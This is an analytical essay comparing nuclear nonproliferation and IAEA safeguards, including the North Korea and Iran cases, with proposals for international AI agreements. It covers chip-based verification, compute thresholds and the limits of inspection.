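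India, Pakistan and Israel had dangerous rivals and much to gain from a bomb. India had fought a war with China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later. The treaty recognised China's weapons, while India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by giving up its own. Pakistan had little reason to accept a ban that did not bind India, and Israel faced several hostile neighbours with much larger populations. The penalty for staying out, mainly the loss of nuclear fuel and equipment, was too small to change their decisions. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters even lifted this penalty for India, exempting it from the ban on civil trade although it had not joined the treaty.

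### Chips for Peace and NPT+

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an AI version of Eisenhower's offer. O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, wants the United States and its democratic allies to start an agreement that most other states could join. Members would regulate frontier AI within their borders and share the benefits of safe systems, especially with poorer members. They would also work together to keep high-risk systems away from non-members.

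Like Belfield's embargo, the agreement would rely on control of AI chips. O'Keefe estimates that the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the chip supply chain's value. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. The main addition is that the countries that expect to gain most from AI would have a duty to pay for the others.

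*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) uses the name NPT+ for a regime that would limit who may have the most dangerous systems and also set rules for how the holders may use them. The rules on use are the "plus", because the NPT does not tell the five nuclear powers when they may use their bombs. The case for limiting possession is that professional disapproval is too weak to stop someone who can gain a lot from causing harm. The paper opens with a small drug company in North Carolina whose researchers set an AI system to look for toxic molecules. Within hours it had found 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX.

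### Would the offer be worth having?

Besides reactors, a state that joined the NPT got some assurance that its neighbours would not build the bomb. According to Verdier, Sweden's prime minister told the Americans in 1963 that his country could build weapons quickly, but that the decision would depend on whether West Germany did. A similar assurance about AI would matter less to most countries, because few governments expect a neighbour to train a frontier model, and the systems that might harm them are mostly American or Chinese. They would gain more security from strict rules on the leading countries' models than from promises by countries that have no such models. O'Keefe's commitment to domestic regulation and the rules on use in NPT+ could both provide this security, if the leading countries kept to them.

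The material benefits are less certain. Nuclear power required enormous capital and rare expertise, so a country starting out needed help. But anyone with an internet connection can already use advanced AI, and developers release some capable models for anyone to download. Robichaud told CyberScoop that he liked the idea of an agency to spread the benefits, but did not see what market failure it would correct. A subsidy would still matter to a government that could not afford enough computing power for its hospitals and schools. It would matter much more if the leaders in AI stopped selling their best models without restriction, although the agreement would then be relieving a shortage they had created.

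Governments seem to want closer ties to American AI. Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). But this shows only that the benefits attract states. Promising never to build a frontier model would be much harder for them.

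### Could the leaders take it back?

A benefit helps enforce an agreement only if a state that breaks the rules can lose that benefit. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a country leave with the chips and models it had received. Some forms of help are much easier to withdraw than others.

| Benefit | Can the leaders withdraw it? | Does it help the recipient build dangerous AI? |
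|---|---|---|
| Access to a model over the internet | Yes, immediately | Little, though people may misuse the model |
| Reserved capacity in a data centre abroad | Yes, immediately | Little, if the operator can detect training |
| Chips delivered to the country | Not easily, but they become outdated | Yes |
| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | No, because anyone can copy them | Yes |
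| Training for local engineers | No | To some extent |
| Cash | Only future payments | Depends on how the country spends it |

Online access looks ideal to the leaders, but recipients may fear becoming dependent on it, because a hospital system built on a foreign model stops working if Washington cuts it off. Countries that worry about this will ask for chips, weights and training, which are much harder to take back.

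American policy has given them reason to worry. In its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three groups for advanced chip exports and placed almost no limits on a small set of close allies. The Trump administration signalled within four months that it would repeal the rule, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. A government that had planned its data centres around the rule would have had to start again. A treaty obligation like Article IV would be harder to reverse, but O'Keefe's proposal leaves the details of benefit-sharing open.

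The power to withhold also depends on having few suppliers. Verdier notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had a near monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977 and used it to demand full safeguards even from buyers outside the treaty. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that without a cartel, more sellers enter the market and compete for customers. AI already has competing sellers. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would share technology, and the National Institute for Public Policy interprets the proposal as a challenge to Western institutions. A country expelled from Chips for Peace might join the Chinese body, unless the two coordinated as the superpowers did over nuclear exports.

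### Would sharing spread the danger?

Civil nuclear assistance sometimes helped countries build bombs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States. *Spreading Temptation* (2009), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, found that countries which received civil nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced military threats. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek reactors. According to Potter, another statistical study, by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, found that the spread of technology which the NPT encourages offset the treaty's small restraining effect.

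AI partly avoids this problem, because a country can use a model without learning how to train one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States help other countries get useful AI applications, partly so that fewer of them want frontier computing power of their own (CNAS, 2025). Use and capability are harder to separate with a nuclear reactor, because running one trains nuclear engineers and leaves plutonium in the spent fuel. The separation is imperfect for AI too, since someone can misuse a model without owning it, and a cluster of chips large enough to serve a whole country might also be able to train a powerful model.

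### The fairness objection

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose argument Hatz summarises, think that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. They say the Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan for this reason, and that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share a view of what a stable balance in AI would be. This objection applies most strongly to what the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls a strategy of control, which would keep the most advanced AI within a small group of American allies.

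Defenders of an unequal bargain can point out that the NPT was openly unequal and still attracted almost every state. This is a good argument for small and middle-sized countries, many of which disliked the terms but signed because the alternative was worse. It is less relevant to rivals, because the 1968 treaty gave both superpowers privileged status. An AI treaty that recognised both the United States and China as leaders would resemble the NPT, while one that put China among the have-nots would be closer to Baruch's plan. Even privileged status may not be enough, since France and China were both entitled to keep their bombs and did not join until 1992.

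A coalition might be able to enforce AI controls without its rivals for a while. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the superintelligence treaty, argues that countries controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could enforce a ban without worldwide membership. This approach can work on a country that has to buy its chips from the coalition, but O'Keefe acknowledges that China is trying to build an independent chip industry.

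Countries without advanced AI would probably also lose more than countries without nuclear weapons did. A country without nuclear weapons could still have nuclear electricity and radiotherapy, and most of its economy did not depend on either. O'Keefe expects the first countries to develop advanced AI to take an outsized share of the gains and make it harder for others to catch up. Zaidi and Dafoe add that nuclear weapons bring little further strategic advantage once a state is sure it can retaliate after an attack, while nobody can yet see a similar plateau for AI. Leading countries therefore have less reason to stop, and a ban on catching up would give the others more reason for resentment. Benefit-sharing would have to be much more generous than the IAEA's, which some people in poorer countries already find disappointing.

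The leaders could also accept limits on themselves, as Article VI was supposed to require. Kutchesfahani reports that the world's nuclear stockpile has fallen by about 85% from its Cold War peak, but the decline began only in 1988, eighteen years after the treaty took effect. The have-nots had one formal chance to use their leverage, in 1995, when the treaty's original 25-year term ended and members had to decide whether to extend it. They made it permanent, although many were disappointed with the progress on disarmament and feared that the nuclear powers would keep their weapons forever. An AI agreement could require renewal every few years, so that poorer members could refuse if the promised computing power or money had not arrived. But the agreement might then lapse just when the technology was becoming more dangerous.

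## What inspectors can count in nuclear plants and in data centres

Members of an AI agreement would want to know whether the others were complying. The IAEA has checked compliance for nuclear technology for more than half a century, mostly by tracking uranium and plutonium. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives two reasons for this focus. Getting the material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while designing and assembling the weapon is relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. AI has no material quite like this, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and most plans for AI inspection start by counting those.

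### How the IAEA checks a nuclear plant

An NPT member without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The state declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites, and requires operators to keep accounts of the material. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that each plant submits a complete inventory of its material by type, quantity, form and location.

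Even a false declaration is useful, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a reactor.

Inspectors then compare the declaration with the plant. They check the floor plan, count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. They cannot measure everything precisely, so they make quick checks on many containers and careful ones on a random sample. If one container in ten had lost some of its contents, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in a hundred had, inspectors would need a sample of about 300 for the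 same chance. According to Baker, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material.

The agency measures its success against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material a state would need to make one bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, it depends on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The threshold is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel. Some critics think these thresholds are two to eight times too high.

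Inspectors make scheduled visits every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. They also visit at random times, with at least 24 hours' notice. Critics say the schedule is out of date because modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster than those of the 1970s.

### Why the accounts need cameras and seals

To find out whether any material has gone missing, inspectors draw up a balance:

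*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If inspectors find 595 kg, then 5 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have taken it, but it may also be stuck in the pipes, or the measurements may be slightly wrong.

A measurement error of 1% on 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The missing 5 kg is therefore not proof that material was diverted, and a perfect balance would be only weak evidence that none was. Drawing up the balance every month would reduce the error in each one to about 7 kg, less than one significant quantity. But the plant might have to stop work for each count, and errors from a badly calibrated instrument would still add up over the year.

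Seals and cameras provide evidence that does not depend on weighing. Inspectors put a tamper-evident seal on a container after measuring its contents. If the seal is intact six months later, the old measurement still holds and nobody has to open the container. Cameras do the same for storerooms and for areas too radioactive to enter. The seals have features that are hard to counterfeit, and inspectors seal the cameras too.

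When the IAEA finds a discrepancy, it first asks the state to explain. It can then repeat the measurements or request a special inspection, which gives it access beyond the usual places. In principle the agency can report a state because it cannot verify compliance, even without proof of diversion, but in practice it seems to report only serious cases. The first inspections under North Korea's safeguards agreement showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

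Some specialists do not think these methods are enough for the largest plants. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recommends banning commercial plutonium processing and large-scale enrichment unless inspectors can give highly credible assurances that they would detect any significant diversion.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

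Comprehensive safeguards were good at tracking declared material but gave inspectors little power to look for secret sites. Baker reports several explanations: negotiators in the early 1970s expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, doubted that most states could build a complete fuel supply of their own, and thought governments would never accept inspectors with wide search powers.

Iraq showed that relying on these assumptions was a mistake. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had secretly come close to building a nuclear bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones the IAEA had been visiting. The agency had missed the programme despite carrying out the required inspections.

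It responded by using powers it already had, including environmental sampling. An inspector wipes a cloth over a surface, and a laboratory looks for particles of nuclear material that the state's declaration does not explain. In 1997 the agency added to these powers with a model agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that adopt it must also declare related work that involves no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges. Inspectors can visit the places where this work is done at 24 hours' notice and, with some exceptions, can take samples anywhere in the country.

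The protocol binds only the states that ratify it. By 2021, 132 states had it in force alongside a comprehensive agreement, and for 60 of them the IAEA was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared material or activities.

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) call the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq. Baker adds Iran, Libya and Syria to the list of states that built secret facilities the agency failed to notice, though he found no known attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. He knows of no state that has built a secret fuel plant under the Additional Protocol. Iran carried out some undeclared activities while applying the protocol, but environmental samples exposed them.

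This evidence is encouraging but limited, because few states have seriously tested the protocol and the record would not include a programme that was never discovered. Baker doubts that there are many such programmes, since a secret bomb deters nobody and brings no prestige.

The IAEA still has no comprehensive method of its own for finding secret sites. It relies on tips from national intelligence agencies, which use spies, satellites and trade records. The IAEA investigates those tips and gives a verdict that other governments are more likely to trust than an accusation from a rival. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on intelligence agencies in the same way.

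### What AI has instead of plutonium

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods inspectors could use to detect unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs. A government can use five of them without the other side's permission: satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, energy data, customs records and financial records. Three others require access to data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two depend on chips that report where they are or what they are doing.

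Large data centres are hard to overlook because they use a great deal of electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could roughly estimate a site's computing work from its power use, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. Inspectors also cannot use electricity data to distinguish AI training from climate modelling or other heavy computing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), no published study measures how often this method would raise a false alarm.

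Chips in a declared data centre should be easier to count than material in a plutonium plant, because chips are separate objects with serial numbers, whereas plutonium may be dissolved in acid or stuck in the pipes. Many of the IAEA's other methods would also apply to data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the building's design to rule out hidden rooms, and using cameras to show whether anyone removes or tampers with chips. Data centres already have security cameras.

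But inspectors would learn less from an accurate count of chips than from an accurate count of nuclear material. Missing plutonium is evidence of a breach, whereas a chip used for a forbidden training run stays in its rack and looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore need a record of what the chips had been used for as well as where they were.

They would also need it quickly. The IAEA can allow up to a year between some inspections because turning the material into a bomb takes time. An AI model can be copied as soon as training ends, so an inspector who arrives a week later can report the breach but not prevent it.

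### How many chips matter?

Suppose an agreement forbids unlicensed training runs of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Belfield's inspectorate would require approval. An H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the run would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer finishing in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 40 megawatts, which is difficult to hide.

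The number of chips needed falls as training methods and data improve. If it falls to a third of its previous level each year, as Scher and colleagues assumed, then two years later about 3,200 chips could produce an equally capable model, also in 100 days.

More recent work suggests a faster decline. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviews the available estimates and gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% probability that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. At his central estimate, the developer would need only about 290 chips after two years. They would draw about 0.4 megawatts, no more than many commercial buildings.

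| Yearly fall in compute needed | Chips needed now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (Ho's low figure) | 29,000 | 14,500 | 7,200 |
| 3 times (used by Scher and colleagues) | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 29,000 | 2,900 | 290 |
| 50 times (Ho's high figure) | 29,000 | 580 | 12 |

The range is wide because companies often keep their training compute secret and few tests of ability stay useful long enough to show a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but warned that the method was unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reached the figure in its title by weighting some levels of ability more heavily than others.

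Small developers may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that much of the improvement comes from methods that work best in very large training runs. For runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over a decade might be only 20-fold, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold for the field. Ho accepts that scale matters but notes that the study extrapolated a long way from small experiments to the size of modern models. He also thinks better data explain much of the progress.

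All of this makes it hard to define a significant quantity for AI. A threshold for chips would need constant revision, whereas the physics behind the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium does not change from year to year, even if critics dispute the figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more hardware, or start by monitoring a very large share of it. It adds that AI systems may soon automate much of the research behind these gains, which would make the problem worse.

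Inspectors could keep monitoring the most advanced AI projects for some time, even as they lost track of who could reproduce older models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold each year. If that continues, the largest runs in two years will use 25 times as much compute as today's and should still need an enormous data centre.

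### Which tools are ready

Ansari reviewed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI hardware and sorted them by how close they are to use. His main finding is that the tools a treaty would need most are among the least developed.

| Readiness | Examples | What they would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspections, cloud companies' billing records, trade data, power readings | Evidence of large data centres and a rough idea of their activity |
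| Needs engineering work | Chip registry, location checks, identity checks on cloud customers | A record of who has the chips and where |
| Needs research | Secure counters on chips, proof of training, remote off-switches | Evidence of how much training took place, or a way to stop it |
| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only after several governments approve | Joint control of training |

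Location checks are one tool that is nearly ready. A trusted server sends a coded message to a chip and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. Using several servers can narrow down the location. Ansari cites an estimate that a suitable network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

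Software can already help identify AI training inside a cooperative data centre. In one set of tests, it recognised training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. If training is rare, however, many of the jobs it flags will be something else. Suppose 50 of 1,000 computing jobs are training runs, and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It will correctly flag about 48 training runs and wrongly flag about 48 other jobs. Inspectors could therefore use the results to decide what to investigate, but not as grounds for an accusation.

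Proof of training would give inspectors much better evidence. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used. Inspectors would choose some of these intervals at random, repeat the calculations on a computer that both sides trusted and check whether the results matched. They would not have to repeat the whole run, just as nuclear inspectors do not have to open every container. Researchers have described how this could work but have not yet produced a secure and efficient version.

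The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but its makers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering by the owner. Ansari cites estimates that a secure version could take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. Even if chip companies had started in 2026, secure counters would not be in general use until between 2031 and 2034. Ansari worries that by then more countries may be making advanced chips, and that it will be too late to require the counters everywhere.

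Ansari thinks the hardware can be vulnerable to tampering as long as inspectors can detect it. A seal on a nuclear container is easy to break, but inspectors can see that somebody has broken it, and chips could work the same way. This standard is sensible, though inspectors would have to examine the chips in person. Ansari based his readiness ratings on published research rather than his own tests, so they are best treated as an informed guide.

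Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each, considering technical difficulty, institutions, politics and time. She discusses three in detail.

The most feasible measure is a public database of news, research papers, company announcements and shipping information about AI. The IAEA has a similar system for nuclear matters, which collects new items twice a day for analysts to review. Independent researchers could build one for AI without asking any government. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by companies as moderately feasible, because developers already publish some information about their models' abilities and risks. She rates the feasibility of a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre as low.

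That last rating reflects a lack of authority. Listing computers is not difficult, but no international body can demand the list. Krawec's results therefore complement Ansari's. Some of the missing tools need years of engineering, while others need only a government decision. The tool she considers easiest, a public database, would be useful for following open developments but poor at finding what a state is trying to keep secret.

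### Could inspectors protect company secrets?

A frontier developer's code, training methods and trained models are very valuable to its competitors, and probably to foreign governments. Baker, who wrote his study mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, thinks nuclear inspectors have dealt with comparable problems. His closest example comes from the treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), not from the IAEA.

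Those treaties limited weapons that both sides already had. The earliest relied on satellites, because the Soviet Union rejected inspections as a cover for spying. From 1987 the two countries accepted increasingly intrusive checks. About 30 inspectors lived near each monitored missile factory and examined vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but did not enter the factory. Under the 2010 New START treaty, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design.

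These treaties are probably a better precedent for the United States and China than IAEA safeguards are. The IAEA has the right to inspect all nuclear material in most countries, but in the five recognised nuclear powers it checks only selected facilities they have offered, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Under the same arrangement, an AI regulator would have less access to the countries where inspection mattered most than to other countries.

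Baker concludes that verifying rules on large-scale training could become manageable if governments prepared for it. They would need secure chips that showed whether a developer had followed the rules without revealing the model. They would also need to start with a limited inspection system and expand it later, as they did with nuclear safeguards, which at first covered only research reactors. He estimates that inspections would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022.

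His conclusion applies only to training that needs large numbers of specialised chips, and it assumes that engineers will find a way to check a chip's work without revealing its owner's secrets. Three years later, Ansari judged that the necessary tools were still at the research stage.

### Is AI too intangible to inspect?

Many nuclear specialists think the comparison is mistaken. Afina and Lewis point out that nuclear weapons require special materials, and that inspectors can detect secret work from even tiny traces of them. Because AI is mostly software and has uses throughout society, they conclude that it would be difficult or impossible to contain, and that methods like the IAEA's would not work. They suggest other models, including the rules on human gene editing and embryo research.

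According to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Ian Stewart raises similar objections and adds that private companies dominate the AI field. Stewart (2023), *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, also argues that governments will not act together without a consensus that the threat is credible, and that nobody has yet established how AI could destroy the world.

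The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make an economic case against the nuclear model in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They regard the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. In AI, chips come closest to meeting that condition, but smugglers have already moved advanced ones into China, and Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Inspectors may also have no obvious threshold to enforce. Horowitz and Kahn think that AI's military value increases gradually with its performance, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position.

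Supporters of chip controls can reply that nuclear safeguards do not contain knowledge either. Physicists all over the world understand how a bomb works, so the IAEA concentrates on nuclear material, which is the scarce ingredient. For frontier AI, the scarce ingredient is computing power. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make reasonably advanced chips in 2023, and that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, dominated production of the best ones. TSMC depended on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. The chips in use are also concentrated. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%, according to figures in Gomes (2026), *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Inspectors with full access to those two countries could therefore cover about 90% of that computing performance.

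Private ownership and civilian uses do not rule out inspection. The IAEA visits commercial nuclear plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has 193 member states, inspects commercial chemical plants whose products have many ordinary uses. By contrast, the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) conclude from these cases that effective verification will probably be necessary for any AI agreement.

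This reply rebuts the claim that software makes inspection impossible, but not Stewart's point about consensus, because inspectors can only check a rule that governments have already agreed to. The reply would also be weaker if powerful AI stopped requiring many scarce chips.

### Open models and smaller training runs

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so control over chips no longer gives control over the model. A person who downloads a model can copy it as often as they like, whereas a country that receives one nuclear weapon does not gain the means to make a thousand more. Training the model may have required an enormous data centre, but running a copy may require only a laptop or a small server.

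Gomes reports that by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and that free software made it easy to run smaller ones on ordinary computers. Users can also adapt a model with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. Such work falls well below the thresholds in most proposed agreements. Inspectors who counted every large data centre would still not know who was using these models or for what purpose.

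Gomes would rather put safeguards into hardware than have governments ban open models. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and downloading one may be their best chance of having AI that does not depend on a foreign company. A ban might also push people towards suppliers that nobody monitors. But hardware safeguards rely on tools that are still in development, and they would do little about the computers that people already own.

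Training is also becoming less centralised. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, on computers on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, and Ansari says it is unclear whether the approach can keep up with the largest data centres. If it can, inspectors might within a decade no longer be able to assume that a powerful training run takes place in one conspicuous building.

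Smuggling would matter more as the number of chips needed fell. By December 2025, the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to Gomes. At about $31,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips, which is far too few to carry out the 10²⁶ run in 100 days now but, at Ho's central estimate, would be more than enough to match its result a year later.

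Counting chips can therefore delay the spread of a given ability, but probably cannot stop it. The delay depends on how fast the compute needed for that ability falls. The draft superintelligence treaty would leave at most 16 H100s unmonitored. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, it would take almost seven years before 16 H100s could match, in 100 days, a training run that uses 10²⁶ operations today. If it fell tenfold each year, it would take a little over three years.

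Even that delay disappears if the developer publishes the model, because nobody then needs to repeat the training. To prevent a dangerous model from spreading, a regulator would have to test it and decide whether to allow its release while the developer still held the only copies.

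## What happens when a state refuses inspection

IAEA inspectors cannot punish a state that breaks the rules. They report to the agency's Director General, who takes the matter to its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. If the Board finds that a state has not complied with its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's statute requires the Board to call on the state to fix the breach and to report the state to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The Board can also stop technical help and recommend that the General Conference, where every member state has a vote, suspend the state's rights as a member. Only the Security Council can authorise the use of force or oblige every UN member to impose sanctions. Either decision needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France.

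A state can escape inspection, or the penalties for refusing it, in several ways. It can keep inspectors out, so that they can report only what they were unable to verify. Friendly governments can delay a vote on the IAEA Board or veto a resolution in the UN Security Council. The state can also leave the NPT on three months' notice, which ends its duty to accept full inspections. Other governments may still impose their own sanctions or attack. North Korea and Iran have together tested nearly every part of this system.

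### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single experiment in 1990. The inspectors' samples contradicted this. One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so inspectors could use the amount of americium in a sample to estimate roughly when North Korea had separated the plutonium. It had evidently separated plutonium on several occasions and probably had more than it admitted.

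To find out how much more, the IAEA asked to examine two sites where American satellite photographs suggested that North Korea had hidden nuclear waste. North Korea said they were military sites and refused. The agency demanded a special inspection in February 1993, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but threatened no penalty, and China abstained from the vote.

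North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. The following spring it removed the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors preserve the evidence of past production. The United States prepared sanctions and considered bombing the site. A visit to Pyongyang by former president Jimmy Carter calmed the crisis, and in October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors, which an international consortium would build. Inspectors would not get access to the disputed sites until the reactor project was well advanced.

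The freeze lasted eight years, and North Korea never finished two much larger reactors it had been building. But the promised power reactors fell far behind schedule, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it declared that it would leave the NPT the next day, since it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The Board again reported North Korea to the Council, which did nothing.

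North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. The Council agreed on sanctions within a week, about fourteen years after the inspectors took their samples. Later rounds banned most of the country's main exports and capped its oil imports, but North Korea has carried out five more tests, and outside analysts estimate that it has several dozen warheads. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

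North Korea already had a nuclear bomb by the time sanctions were imposed. Sanctions might have persuaded the government to stop pursuing a bomb in 1993, but after 2006 they had to persuade it to give up one it already had, which is much harder. They may still have discouraged other states from following North Korea's example, but we can't tell that from North Korea's own record.

### Iran until June 2025

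In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building secret nuclear plants. Inspectors then uncovered many years of undeclared work. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in February 2006. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and, when Iran did not comply, adopted a series of sanctions.

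Those sanctions, along with American and European restrictions on Iran's oil and banks, probably helped bring about the 2015 nuclear agreement. Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, to keep no more than 300 kg of it and to accept much closer inspection. Under these limits, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for a bomb. Many of the limits were set to expire after 10 to 15 years.

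The agreement also prevented Russia and China from using their vetoes to protect Iran from the return of UN sanctions. If one of the other parties complained of a serious breach by Iran, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

President Trump left the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the monitoring equipment the agency had installed under the agreement. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had permanently lost track of Iran's centrifuge production.

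A separate dispute concerned traces of uranium that inspectors had found at several undeclared sites. According to Newsday, Iran has given no technically credible account since 2019 of where this uranium came from or where it is now. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's many failures to cooperate over these sites amounted to non-compliance. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

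### The uranium that inspectors cannot find

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran ended the agreement in November after another critical resolution from the Board. Inspectors visited most of the undamaged sites that autumn and winter, but not the bombed ones. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, beginning a new war. Since then the agency has inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

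Its main worry is the uranium that Iran had enriched far beyond the needs of a power plant. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board in June, the Director General, Rafael Grossi, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the first attack began. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 25 kg of uranium-235 to a significant quantity, or roughly one bomb, the sum is:

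*440.9 kg × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235*

*265 kg ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6 significant quantities.*

About ten bombs' worth is a fair estimate, but an upper one, because the material is enriched to "up to 60%". Iran would probably enrich it further, to about 90%, before using it in weapons. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but the IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

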